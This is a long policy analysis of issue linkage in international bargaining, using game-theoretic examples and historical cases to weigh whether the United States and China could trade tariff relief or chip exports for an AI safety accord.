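|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accord | 5 | 3 | fails |
| Tariff truce | 2 | 5 | holds |
| Safety accord and tariff truce | 7 | 8 | holds |
| Farm deal | 3 | 4 | holds |
| Safety accord and farm deal | 8 | 7 | fails |

The safety accord fails alone because a government gains more by cheating than it loses from the penalty. The penalty for breaking the tariff truce exceeds the gain from cheating by enough to cover that shortfall, so linking the two can sustain both. Gains and penalties are summed across the linked deals because a government that knows one breach will end all cooperation might as well cheat on everything at once. The farm deal also holds alone, but its penalty exceeds the gain from cheating by too little to cover the accord's shortfall. If the governments tie the farm deal to the accord and insist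 on all or nothing, they lose both, including farm cooperation that would have lasted.

Several researchers developed this result. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied pairs of players in several prisoner's dilemmas at once. In each game, cheating always benefits a player in the short run, though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. McGinnis showed that linking the games could sustain cooperation that would fail in a single game. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied when companies that compete in several markets find it easier to collude. Their work also implies that joining two identical issues between identical countries gains nothing, because the temptation to cheat and the penalty for cheating double together. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation,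 and Policy Cooperation*, extended the analysis to agreements between governments.

Whether linking the farm deal to the accord helps or hurts depends on how patient the two sides are. Cooperation requires their patience, δ, to be at least g/(g+c), which is about 0.43 for the farm deal alone, 0.53 for the joint package and 0.63 for the accord alone. If δ is between 0.53 and 0.63, the accord holds only if it is linked to the farm deal. If δ is between 0.43 and 0.53, the link makes the farm deal fail, even though it would have held alone. Above 0.63, both agreements hold without the link.

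Spagnolo was more optimistic about linkage than the farm example suggests, and concluded that one grand agreement is usually best. That result depends on governments designing the agreement well. At δ = 0.5, they could shrink the safety accord instead of giving up on the package. If halving the accord halves both its temptation and its penalty, the package's g and c are both 5.5, and it just holds. Without the link, they could not have sustained even half the accord.

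However, linking two issues often improves cooperation on one by reducing it on the other. Limão found that this happens when the issues are independent, and that cooperation falls on the one that was easier to enforce. Limão cites laboratory experiments by Phillips and Mason in which linkage likewise increased cooperation in one market and reduced it in the other. An exporter who faced higher tariffs so that an AI accord could survive would have good reason to object.

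Linking two issues can increase cooperation on both if a government would gain less from cheating on both together than the sum of its gains from cheating on each separately. In the farm package, a joint gain of 6.5 instead of 8 would be enough. Chips and AI safety may work the other way, because secretly exceeding a limit on training runs would be worth more to a developer that had also obtained forbidden chips. Spagnolo points out that a government could cheat on both issues whether or not they were linked. Keeping them apart helps mainly if separate, independent agencies handle them and cannot easily coordinate cheating, and if linking would end that independence.

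McGinnis warned that cooperation built on linkage is "often very brittle". The package of accord and truce holds only because the total loss from cheating exceeds the total gain by 1. If negotiators add a third issue with a gain of 4 from cheating and a loss of 2, the total gain becomes 11 and the total loss 10, and the whole package fails. The safety accord would also collapse, without any change in AI, if China found other buyers for its exports and its loss from a broken truce fell from 5 to 3.5.

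The calculation also assumes that cooperation never resumes. With δ = 0.5, losing 8 in each of the next two periods has a present value of 4 + 2 = 6, which is less than the 7 gained by cheating. A third period of losses brings the total to 7, equal to the gain. Washington and Beijing reached their current truce after a round of tariffs and rare-earth controls, so a government tempted to cheat might reasonably expect another reconciliation. Raising c would make the threat more effective, but a country with more to lose from a breakdown is also easier to pressure for concessions. A widening gap in AI capability could also cause problems by changing what each side gains from cheating.

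### Breaches that nobody sees

Limão assumes that each government sees what the other has done at the end of every period. This is reasonable for tariffs, because importers notice when they have to pay them. But a laboratory that skips a safety test or secretly trains a forbidden model may leave no sign that a foreign government can see.

Linking the safety accord to the truce can increase the penalty for a known breach, but it cannot replace verification. A government that cheated on safety alone and kept to the truce would gain 5, and would lose 8 in future cooperation if the other side found out. With an even chance of discovery, the expected loss is 4, so the government still benefits from cheating. The chance of discovery has to reach 62.5 per cent before the expected loss matches the gain. If discovery is impossible, the trade penalty has no effect, however large it is.

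Linkage also makes mistaken accusations more damaging. Suppose each period carries a 10 per cent chance that one government mistakes the other's malfunctioning model for a deliberate breach, and that any apparent breach ends the whole package. Even if both governments were honest, their agreement would last ten periods on average, and they would then lose the tariff truce along with the safety accord. They could investigate before retaliating, but a longer investigation also gives a real cheat more time.

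### Whether governments would choose the link

Most of the theory covers what happens after governments have linked two issues. Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, asked whether governments would agree to link them. Their example links an environmental agreement, which benefits even countries that stay out, to a research agreement whose benefits go mainly to members. Countries first vote on whether to link the two, then decide what to sign, and finally set their policies.

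Linking an environmental agreement to a research agreement draws more countries into environmental cooperation, because staying out means losing the research benefits. But it can drive some countries out of research cooperation, because they can no longer join it without taking on the environmental obligations. The linked agreement has at least as many members as the environmental agreement would have alone, and no more than the research agreement would have alone. Countries vote for the link only if the environmental gain outweighs what they may lose on research plus any extra negotiating costs.

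The vote has to be unanimous, and Carraro and Marchiori assume that each country is cautious and agrees to link the issues only if its worst outcome with the link is better than its best outcome without it. The requirement is less strict under majority voting, or when outsiders get very little of the research benefit.

Conconi describes another model, by Conconi and Perroni, in which a rule that forces countries to negotiate trade and the environment together can help or hinder. The rule is more likely to help if the environmental stakes are small compared with trade. If compliance is expensive and outsiders gain little from other countries' partial agreements, the rule can make staying out of all agreements attractive to a country.

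These models involve more than two countries, and the countries in Carraro and Marchiori's model are identical, so the models fit the United States and China only loosely. The unanimity requirement still applies, because either government can refuse to link issues by keeping one off the agenda. The comparison with separate talks also applies, since a package that is better for a government than no deal may still be worse than what it could get by negotiating each issue separately.

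In the earlier example, the farm deal is worth 4 per period to Washington and the safety accord another 3. American officials may not know whether Beijing's δ is 0.5, in which case the package collapses, or 0.55, in which case it holds. Keeping the issues separate secures the 4 from the farm deal, while linking them brings 7 if the package holds and nothing if it collapses. Even ignoring what Washington would lose while Beijing was cheating, linking has the higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 57 per cent. If the larger negotiation reduces Washington's payoff by 1 per period whether or not the package holds, the chance must exceed 71 per cent. Under Carraro and Marchiori's cautious rule, Washington would link the issues only if it were certain the package would hold.

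## What past negotiations show about linkage

Governments seldom offer to link issues when they negotiate military alliances. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, counted 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Only 20 included a recorded economic offer, 12 on trade and eight on aid. The low number fits Morrow's argument that states withhold offers for fear of looking weak, though historians may also have left some offers out of the record.

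### Trade offers in alliance talks

Of the 308 negotiations, 127 failed. Most datasets omit failed negotiations because they produce no treaty, but without them nobody can tell whether an offer made a difference. Poast found the failures in published diplomatic histories. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain suppress rebellions in its colonies if Spain opened them to trade, and Spain refused.

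Poast then used matching, pairing each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not. The paired negotiations were alike in such respects as the size of the participants' armies, whether the participants shared borders and whether a major crisis was near. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, put the effect of an economic offer at 36 percentage points for 1860 to 1945. That figure is probably too high, because historians may have overlooked some offers in talks that failed, which would make the recorded offers look more successful than they were. When Poast allowed for this, the effect could be no larger than 23 points.

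Between 1815 and 1859, trade offers appear to have lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though the estimate rests on a handful of offers, so its size is unreliable. Poast's explanation is that free trade deals became an accepted tool of European diplomacy only after Britain and France signed one in 1860, and that many governments had previously suspected Britain's motives for promoting them. This fits the theory that linkage works only if the other side values the concession. An American offer could fail in the same way if Beijing distrusts what is offered or expects to stop needing it soon.

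States may add issues to a treaty only when they are already likely to agree. Matching cannot fully rule this out, because it compares negotiations on what historians can measure, and nobody can measure how badly each leader wanted a deal.

Poast (2013) also tested whether linkage makes states keep their promises. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are so exposed to invasion that allies are tempted to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than other buffer states, and their allies broke the terms less often. Poast concluded that if linkage helps in such a hard case, it should help almost anywhere. That conclusion seems too strong, because allies usually have a common enemy and want each other to be strong, whereas the United States and China each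 worry about the other's strength in AI.

### Farm trade between allies

Farm lobbies in Japan and Europe resisted American exports for decades, so agriculture is a hard test of whether linkage can overcome domestic opposition. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studied US negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999 and found that both opened their farm markets more when an institution tied agriculture to industrial issues. An earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), estimated the effect from 153 cases with Japan and 114 with the EU. The table gives the percentage-point change in the predicted chance of a major opening, with everything else held constant.

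| Feature of the negotiation | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link to industrial issues | +70 | +41 |
| Ruling that the farm policy broke trade law | +66 | no clear effect |
| Legal consultations before any ruling | no clear effect | +24 |
| Strongest American threat | +38 | no clear effect |

A link counted as strong when the formal agenda made the talks all or nothing, as in the Uruguay Round. Davis argued that such an agenda works by changing who lobbies. When the head of the trade organization put every part of the round into a single draft in December 1991, Japan's exporters endorsed it at once and urged their government to be more flexible on farming. Japan ended its ban on rice imports two years later. But in the 1998 Asia-Pacific trade talks, each country could choose which parts to accept. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and the government refused even a small concession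 on fish.

Threats were less effective than issue linkage. In Japan, their effect depended on the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's share of seats in the lower house. Under a severe threat, the party had a 15 per cent chance of making a major concession if it held 40 per cent of the seats and a 74 per cent chance if it held 60 per cent, presumably because it could then risk angering some farmers. These figures are partly extrapolation, since no farm dispute with Japan in the data reached the point of sanctions. The United States did impose sanctions on Europe in 1999, putting duties of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of exports, but the EU kept both its ban on hormone-treated beef and its rules on bananas.

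Most of the strongly linked cases in these data came from the Uruguay Round, so the effect of linkage is hard to separate from the effect of the round itself. The round also lasted eight years and opened America's own farm protection to negotiation. Davis counted each commodity separately, so a single legal dispute over 12 Japanese products became 12 cases, and the evidence is thinner than the total of 267 suggests. More importantly for AI, the trade organization made the package credible, and the US and China have no such institution to support their talks.

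### Candour in the European Union

Linkage may also affect how honestly governments bargain. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, argued that this depends on whether interests are "offsetting", meaning that each side cares most about a different issue. If one government cares mainly about chips and the other mainly about safety, each can say so, because honesty helps them find a trade that suits both. If both care mainly about chips, each has a reason to pretend that safety matters to it as well, so that it can demand something in return for conceding on safety.

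McKibben interviewed 118 representatives of EU member states about five rounds of bargaining over three laws, on batteries, cross-border services and racism. She used the interviews to score each state's strategy in each round, which gave 129 observations. Scores ranged from 0, for tactics meant to force concessions from others, to 11, for large concessions offered without conditions. In a typical round, a state had a 29.6 per cent chance of scoring above 6. When interests were one standard deviation more offsetting than usual, the chance rose to 83.5 per cent.

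These scores measure concessions, while the evidence on honesty comes from a formal argument and case studies. The services law is the most useful case because governments negotiated it in two phases. They bargained more cooperatively in the second phase, the only one in which their interests offset each other. But much of the evidence comes from five rounds, which may have differed in ways that McKibben did not measure.

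Two of McKibben's other findings are discouraging for Washington and Beijing. States with more voting weight bargained less cooperatively in most versions of the analysis, and so did all states when an issue attracted a lot of publicity. The EU cases also involved low politics, in which no state's security is at stake. The European Commission largely put the packages together, so no member state had to reveal anything by proposing one.

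### Okinawa and the textile dispute

President Richard Nixon's tapes and papers show in unusual detail why a government uses linkage in one dispute and refuses it in another. Nixon owed a political debt to the textile mills of the American South, which wanted protection from Japanese imports. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, had promised to end the American occupation of the island of Okinawa, which dated from the Second World War. According to Musgrave, Nixon decided to link the two issues around May 1969, after his advisers concluded that Tokyo would not give way on either alone.

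The Japanese resisted linking textiles to Okinawa, fearing that it would weaken their position. Kissinger and Kei Wakaizumi, Sato's private envoy, then secretly worked out a deal and scripted the November 1969 summit line by line. Sato promised to restrain textile exports and secretly accepted American terms on the use of nuclear weapons in Okinawa, and Nixon agreed to return the island.

Sato could not deliver the restraints he had promised because textile exporters, an important part of his coalition, blocked them for almost two years. The White House kept the two issues linked and reminded Sato that southern senators could defeat the Okinawa treaty. In August 1971 Nixon put a surtax on imports, and in September he told Japan's foreign minister that 15 October was the last date for an amicable settlement. The minister asked what would happen after that, and Nixon replied that he could not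 say. Japan signed on 15 October, and the Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November.

Linkage got Nixon the promise, but the surtax and the deadline may have done more to produce the textile agreement. The threat to keep Okinawa was also weaker than it looked, because Kissinger believed that refusing to negotiate could cost the United States its bases there. Wakaizumi later called the affair an "act of historic folly", given how little textiles mattered to either economy. Nixon privately agreed that textiles alone were not worth the trouble, but he wanted a success to show Congress, which might otherwise have passed much broader import limits.

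In April 1971 Nixon had a similar opportunity with Taiwan, which also depended on American protection and sold textiles to the United States. He rejected both Connally's idea of troop cuts and a staff proposal to offer Taiwan two or three submarines as an inducement, both times to protect the secret approach to Beijing. The textile dispute with Taiwan waited until Japan had settled. The industry's demands were much the same in the two cases, but a link with Taiwan would have done more damage to the approach to Beijing, which Nixon valued more than a textile deal. A president who put the trade truce with China first might keep AI out of a package for the same reason.

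The United States had nothing to link in its talks with Canada. It wanted Canada to limit its exports too, but could not credibly threaten to stop defending a neighbour whose territory it needed for its own defence. Canada refused, and by 1972 Nixon had more or less given up. Musgrave also reviewed the British–Japanese alliance of 1902 to 1923 and found linkage only between 1907 and 1911, when Japan wanted British support for its position in Manchuria and Korea, and Britain wanted lower Japanese tariffs. Afterwards Britain had little left to offer on security.

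### Soviet trade and Jewish emigration

The Soviet Union is a closer parallel to China than any of these allies. In October 1972 Washington and Moscow signed a trade agreement that would have given Soviet goods the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Moscow had just made emigration harder, partly by charging a heavy tax on emigrants with a higher education, many of whom were Jewish. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to the trade bill. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj 2005) explains that the amendment made free emigration a condition of trade benefits, including normal tariffs and access to American government credit, and that Congress extended it to every country with a "nonmarket economy". A president could waive the condition but had to renew the waiver periodically.

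Here Congress imposed the link against the wishes of the White House, which preferred to raise emigration in private. The threat seemed to work before the amendment became law, and Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973. On 18 October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters setting out what Moscow was expected to do in return for a waiver, and Jackson publicly announced the terms, including a target of 60,000 emigrants a year. Soviet leaders denied having agreed to them.

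President Gerald Ford signed the bill in January 1975, and within two weeks Moscow repudiated the 1972 agreement. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* (1975) reported that senators were surprised. Jackson still defended linking trade to emigration and called on Ford and Kissinger to keep to the October compromise, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices* (1975). Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

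The Jackson-Vanik amendment may not have been the main reason for the Soviet refusal. Congress had also put a low ceiling on government credits for the Soviet Union, whose leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. With so little credit on offer, they had less to lose by refusing. The public announcement also made any concession look like surrender.

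The same entry credits the amendment with a longer-term influence, because emigration rose whenever Moscow wanted American trade. Emigration climbed again in 1978 and 1979 and reached 213,042 in 1990. But Moscow also wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty in 1979, and by 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls on Soviet life generally. Emigration had also grown from a few hundred in 1968 to its 1973 level before the amendment became law. Kissinger took that earlier growth as proof that private diplomacy worked better.

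The amendment also applied to China, whose normal US tariff rates depended on a yearly waiver until the end of 2001. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal conditional on progress on human rights. Beijing conceded little. American companies lobbied hard against losing the Chinese market, and in May 1994 Clinton renewed the waiver anyway and dropped the condition. Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would have cost many American businesses a lot of money.

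### Kissinger's linkage and the two SALT agreements

Nixon and Kissinger made linkage a general policy towards Moscow. In February 1969 Nixon told his senior officials that the United States could not cooperate with the Soviet Union in one area for long while confronting it in another. Moscow was eager to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but Nixon held off until November 1969, hoping to get Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East.

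Nixon got little of the help he sought from the Soviet Union over Vietnam. North Vietnam launched a large offensive in the spring of 1972 with Soviet weapons, and on 8 May Nixon announced that the United States was mining North Vietnam's harbours. He was due in Moscow two weeks later. Soviet leaders could have linked the two issues themselves by cancelling the summit, but they received him, and on 26 May the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles.

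The SALT I agreements were reached under a policy of linkage, but it is doubtful that linkage produced them. Both governments wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences. The Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in the number of land-based long-range missiles, and the interim agreement let it keep that lead. Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 had also given Soviet leaders a strong reason to improve relations with the United States.

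The Berlin settlement from the same period provides better evidence for linkage. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 that accepted the borders of postwar Europe, but refused to ratify it until the Soviet Union guaranteed access to West Berlin. Moscow answered that the Berlin agreement would take effect only after West Germany had ratified the treaty. The treaty and the Berlin agreement both came into force on 3 June 1972. Each side valued the other's concession, and because the exchange was simultaneous, neither had to trust the other.

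President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 with a second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, as one of his main foreign policy aims. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996) attributes the slow pace of arms control talks partly to the number of organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons. Carter's administration generally held that arms control should be judged on its own merits, whatever Moscow did elsewhere. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was less sure, and wanted to penalize Moscow for sending weapons and Cuban troops to the Horn of Africa. Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II on 18 June 1979.

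After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate on the SALT II treaty. The White House's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty* (1980) says Carter still thought ratification was in the national interest, but that the invasion made it "inappropriate at this time". *Address by President Carter to the Nation* lists the delay alongside other penalties, such as postponing new consulates and most cultural exchanges.

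Carter said only that he would keep the treaty under review as circumstances changed. He did not offer to revive it if Soviet troops left Afghanistan, so this was closer to spillover than to a bargain. He may also have had little choice. Ratification needed 67 votes in the Senate, and the treaty had been in trouble there since the autumn, when a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba held up the hearings. The specialists Southerland interviewed for *Delay on SALT* doubted that the Senate would approve it in 1980, if ever, and the Senate never did.

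Even without ratification, Washington and Moscow broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them after accusing Moscow of violations. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* points out that signing had legally obliged each country not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The quarrel over Afghanistan stopped ratification, but both militaries still preferred limits to an open race, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. An AI agreement would be much less likely to survive without ratification, because neither government can count the other's training runs by satellite.

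### Taiwan, climate and nuclear talks

Beijing has twice broken off talks on a shared danger because of Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures, cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending five kinds of cooperation, including climate talks and work against illegal drugs.

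Pelosi had already left, so the suspension could not undo her visit, and Beijing named no specific concession that would end the suspension. Beijing probably wanted to make another visit like it less likely. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, complained that the suspension punished the whole world instead of the United States. Washington did not change its policy on Taiwan. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume the climate talks when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022. By then Xi had got through a Communist Party congress at which looking soft on Taiwan would have hurt him politically. A year later the two countries issued a joint climate statement saying, for the first time, that their future national targets would cover all greenhouse gases.

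The second case is closer to linkage in the strict sense. In November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it was holding off on another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It added that Washington had to respect China's core interests to create the conditions for dialogue, so this time China demanded something in return for resuming talks. Biden did not meet that demand, and no second round had taken place when he left office in January 2025.

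Beijing may have used Taiwan as a convenient reason to suspend the talks. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has long argued that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Even before July, American officials had complained that Beijing was not responding in substance to their proposals. Four months after the suspension, Xi and Biden still reached their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. It required no inspections and revealed nothing about China's arsenal, which suggests that Beijing suspended the talks at least as much to avoid scrutiny of its arsenal as to punish Washington.

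In both cases Beijing chose talks that Washington had been keen to hold and that China could lose with little harm to itself. An AI dialogue fits that description well. Calling off a meeting on AI incidents would make headlines without reducing Chinese exports.

### The fentanyl tariff

The suspension of August 2022 also gave Beijing leverage. American officials wanted help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing more than 70,000 Americans a year and that Mexican gangs made largely from Chinese chemicals. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drugs. At the same time, the Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. American officials acknowledged that the listing had hindered cooperation. In 2024 a joint working group began to meet, and China imposed controls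 on three more fentanyl ingredients. Of all the cases here, this is the closest to "chips for safety", since Washington eased an export control and Beijing acted against a danger from non-state groups. But the listing that Washington gave up had little strategic value.

President Donald Trump used a threat instead. In February 2025 he put a 10 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods, citing fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. Beijing called fentanyl an American problem and retaliated with tariffs, including on American farm products. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, Trump agreed to cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10 per cent. According to the White House, China would stop shipping certain chemicals to North America and control exports of others worldwide. The cut took effect on 10 November, the same day China announced that exporters would need a licence to send 13 chemicals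 to the United States, Canada or Mexico.

The timing suggests the two steps were almost certainly linked. It is less clear that the tariff moved Beijing to act. The same meeting produced a one-year truce under which China suspended new controls on rare earths and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. Beijing might have accepted the chemical controls to get that rule suspended. Controlling a list of chemicals is also a small concession for China, which had tightened its rules on fentanyl ingredients before, including in 2024, when there was no fentanyl tariff.

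American overdose deaths are a poor measure of whether the deal worked, because they began to fall in 2023 and dropped by about a quarter in 2024, before Trump imposed the tariff. It is easy to check that a licensing rule exists, but much harder to tell whether Chinese police are stopping the brokers who mislabel their shipments.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorize tariffs. The ruling ended the remaining 10 per cent tariff, which Washington could otherwise have lifted as a further reward or raised again if Beijing stopped enforcing its rules.

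## Chip export controls as reward and as pressure

In the earlier package, Washington cut tariffs in return for an AI safety accord, and each government had a net gain of 3. The total was a simple sum because a tariff cut does not make an AI model safer or more dangerous. But if Washington trades advanced chips for a safety promise, it supplies the computing power that Chinese companies need to build the models the promise covers.

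### When the payment affects what it buys

Suppose Washington offers access to advanced chips instead of tariff relief. Like the tariff cuts, the access alone is worth −3 to the United States and +5 to China. The accord alone is still worth +6 to the United States and −2 to China. If the chips had no effect on the accord, each side would gain 3 and both would sign.

But extra computing power would let Chinese developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner and make secretly breaking the accord more rewarding. If this cuts the accord's value to the United States from 6 to 2, the package is worth −1 to Washington and the deal fails.

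Chips could also make a deal easier by narrowing China's gap with the United States. A country that is behind may resist limits because they would keep it behind. Suppose that, for this reason, a stricter accord would mean a loss of 6 for China. Chip access worth 5 would not offset that loss. But if the chips also narrowed the gap, the loss from the same limits might be only 3, and China would gain 2 from the package. To keep the comparison simple, the table leaves the stricter accord's value to the United States at 6.

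| Package | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and chips, no effect on each other | 6 − 3 = +3 | −2 + 5 = +3 | both sign |
| Same, but chips make Chinese models more dangerous | 2 − 3 = −1 | −2 + 5 = +3 | US refuses |
| Stricter accord and chips, no effect on each other | 6 − 3 = +3 | −6 + 5 = −1 | China refuses |
| Same, but chips make restraint cheaper for China | 6 − 3 = +3 | −3 + 5 = +2 | both sign |

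For each government, the general rule is

value of package = value of accord + value of chips + k,

where k is the interaction between the two issues. When chips make Chinese models more dangerous, k is −4 for the United States, and Washington refuses whenever k is below −3. When chips make restraint cheaper, k is +3 for China, which needs more than +1 to sign. Most theoretical work on bargaining over several issues leaves k out by assuming that values add up across issues, as Leroux and Marrouch (2011), in *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, point out.

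American experts disagree about the sign of k partly because they fear different things. An accord that kept Chinese models away from terrorists would prevent more harm if those models were more capable, so exporting chips to China could make the accord more valuable to Washington. But officials who mainly fear the Chinese military would see the chips as strengthening a threat that such an accord would not restrain.

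A smaller concession might make the deal that Washington refused acceptable to both sides. Let s be the share of full chip access that Washington grants, and suppose that the US loss from granting access and the damage to the accord both grow in proportion to s. The package is then worth 6 − 7s to the United States and −2 + 5s to China, and both gain if s is between 40 and about 86 per cent. At half access, the United States gains 2.5 and China 0.5. Unlike tariff cuts, however, chips accumulate. A company that buys half its chips this year and half next year ends up with all of them, so Washington would have to limit the total as well as the yearly shipments.

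### The argument for chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks a deal that trades chips for safety is worth considering. He told The Wire China that he supported export controls in early 2023 but began to doubt them as Chinese models improved, and that an eight-day trip to China in 2026 added to his doubts.

Mallaby is most worried about criminals and terrorists. Chinese companies release many capable models with open weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Mallaby says in the podcast debate *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that when attackers used American models for a cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut off their access. No company can do that to a model running on the attackers' own computers. An American ban on open weights would achieve little while Chinese ones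 remained available, so Washington needs Beijing to agree. Mallaby expects other countries would then have to follow, because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

Mallaby also believes that China might be willing. In about 30 conversations with Chinese researchers and executives, people raised AI safety unprompted. But the translator of his book warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster. Mallaby presents the conversations as evidence against the view that nobody in China cares about safety, and they don't prove much more than that.

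Mallaby argues that the controls achieve little, since Chinese developers are only about six months behind. If he is right, the United States would give up little by easing them, but China might not offer much in return. A trade makes sense only if Beijing values getting the chips more than Washington values withholding them. That is possible, because the controls can cost Chinese companies a lot of money without putting China's best models far behind.

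Mallaby would loosen the controls only as a "sweetener" for an agreement under which both governments would review models before release and forbid open weights for dangerous ones. He cites as a precedent the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which Washington and Moscow built while they distrusted each other. The Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith told him the comparison was weak because inspectors can tell a nuclear weapon from a civilian reactor, while the same AI model can serve both civilian and military purposes.

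Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, wants safety talks but opposes offering chips in exchange for them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. An offer of chips would have rewarded China for treating a safety meeting as a trade negotiation.

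Singer thinks Chinese attitudes have changed since then. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If Beijing already wants such tests, Washington does not need to offer anything in return for them. That argument works well for the exchange of testing methods that Singer proposes, but less well for a ban on open weights, because Chinese companies could lose many of their users abroad.

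China might restrict open weights anyway. The head of one Chinese AI company told Mallaby that the company was not sure how much longer it could keep releasing them. When The Wire China asked whether that would make talks unnecessary, Mallaby answered that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies release it abroad, where it would mostly disrupt Western networks. If so, the promise most worth bargaining for concerns what Chinese companies release outside China.

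### Whether Beijing still wants the chips

In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip Washington had previously withheld. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Their combined limit would be about 750,000 chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby that H200 sales could add about as much computing power as China produces in a year.

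Almost none of these chips have reached China. In July an American trade official said "very few" had arrived in China and Hong Kong combined. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that in September Chinese customs were still blocking the chips that Washington had licensed.

Trump said in May that China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own. Fudan University blamed the licence terms. The US government takes a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. If the terms are the main obstacle, Washington could still get something in return for improving them, but better terms would make little difference if Beijing refuses to depend on American chips at all.

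Reports conflict on how much Beijing wants looser chip controls. The Star's *The China trade deal can't go soft on chips* (June 2025) described them as one of the things China wanted most. By May 2026, looser controls no longer seemed to be a top priority, according to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). Trivium, a research firm, thinks Chinese officials tolerate the existing controls because the restrictions force companies to use Chinese chips. In November, MacCarthy similarly argued in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that Beijing would rather accept weaker chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently.

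Roytburg reported in September that looser controls were one of Xi's top requests. Chinese executives also complain about the chip shortage. One at a large cloud company said getting the restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo that argues for tighter controls.

These accounts are compatible if Chinese companies want chips now while the government cares more about self-reliance. Beijing may also want chipmaking tools instead, since they would help China make its own chips, while buying finished ones keeps it dependent on Nvidia. Tools would be a much bigger concession for Washington because China could use them for years.

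The customs block is stronger evidence than anything officials say, because it deprives Chinese developers of computing power that they want. It suggests that H200s on the present terms are worth much less to Beijing than the 5 assumed in the example. If they were worth only 1, the first package in the table would leave China worse off by 1, and China would refuse it.

Trivium adds that Beijing will tolerate the existing controls as long as Washington does not sharply tighten them. A promise not to tighten them might therefore be worth more to Beijing than another batch of H200s. But it would be hard to believe, because the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

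### Paying with tariffs

Tariff relief leaves the value of the accord almost unchanged. Chinese exporters might invest some of their extra income in data centres, but the effect would be small and indirect. In the example, the United States gains 3 if it grants tariff relief and loses 1 if it grants full chip access and the chips damage the accord.

Chips have one political advantage over lower tariffs, in that they would directly compensate the Chinese AI companies that a safety accord would constrain, while lower tariffs would mostly help exporters. Similarly, Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, points out that if a country's military is blocking a concession, aid to the military may work where aid to the government would not.

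But Chinese chipmakers would probably object. They supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Beijing has spent years building them up, so they may have more influence than the AI companies that want to buy American chips.

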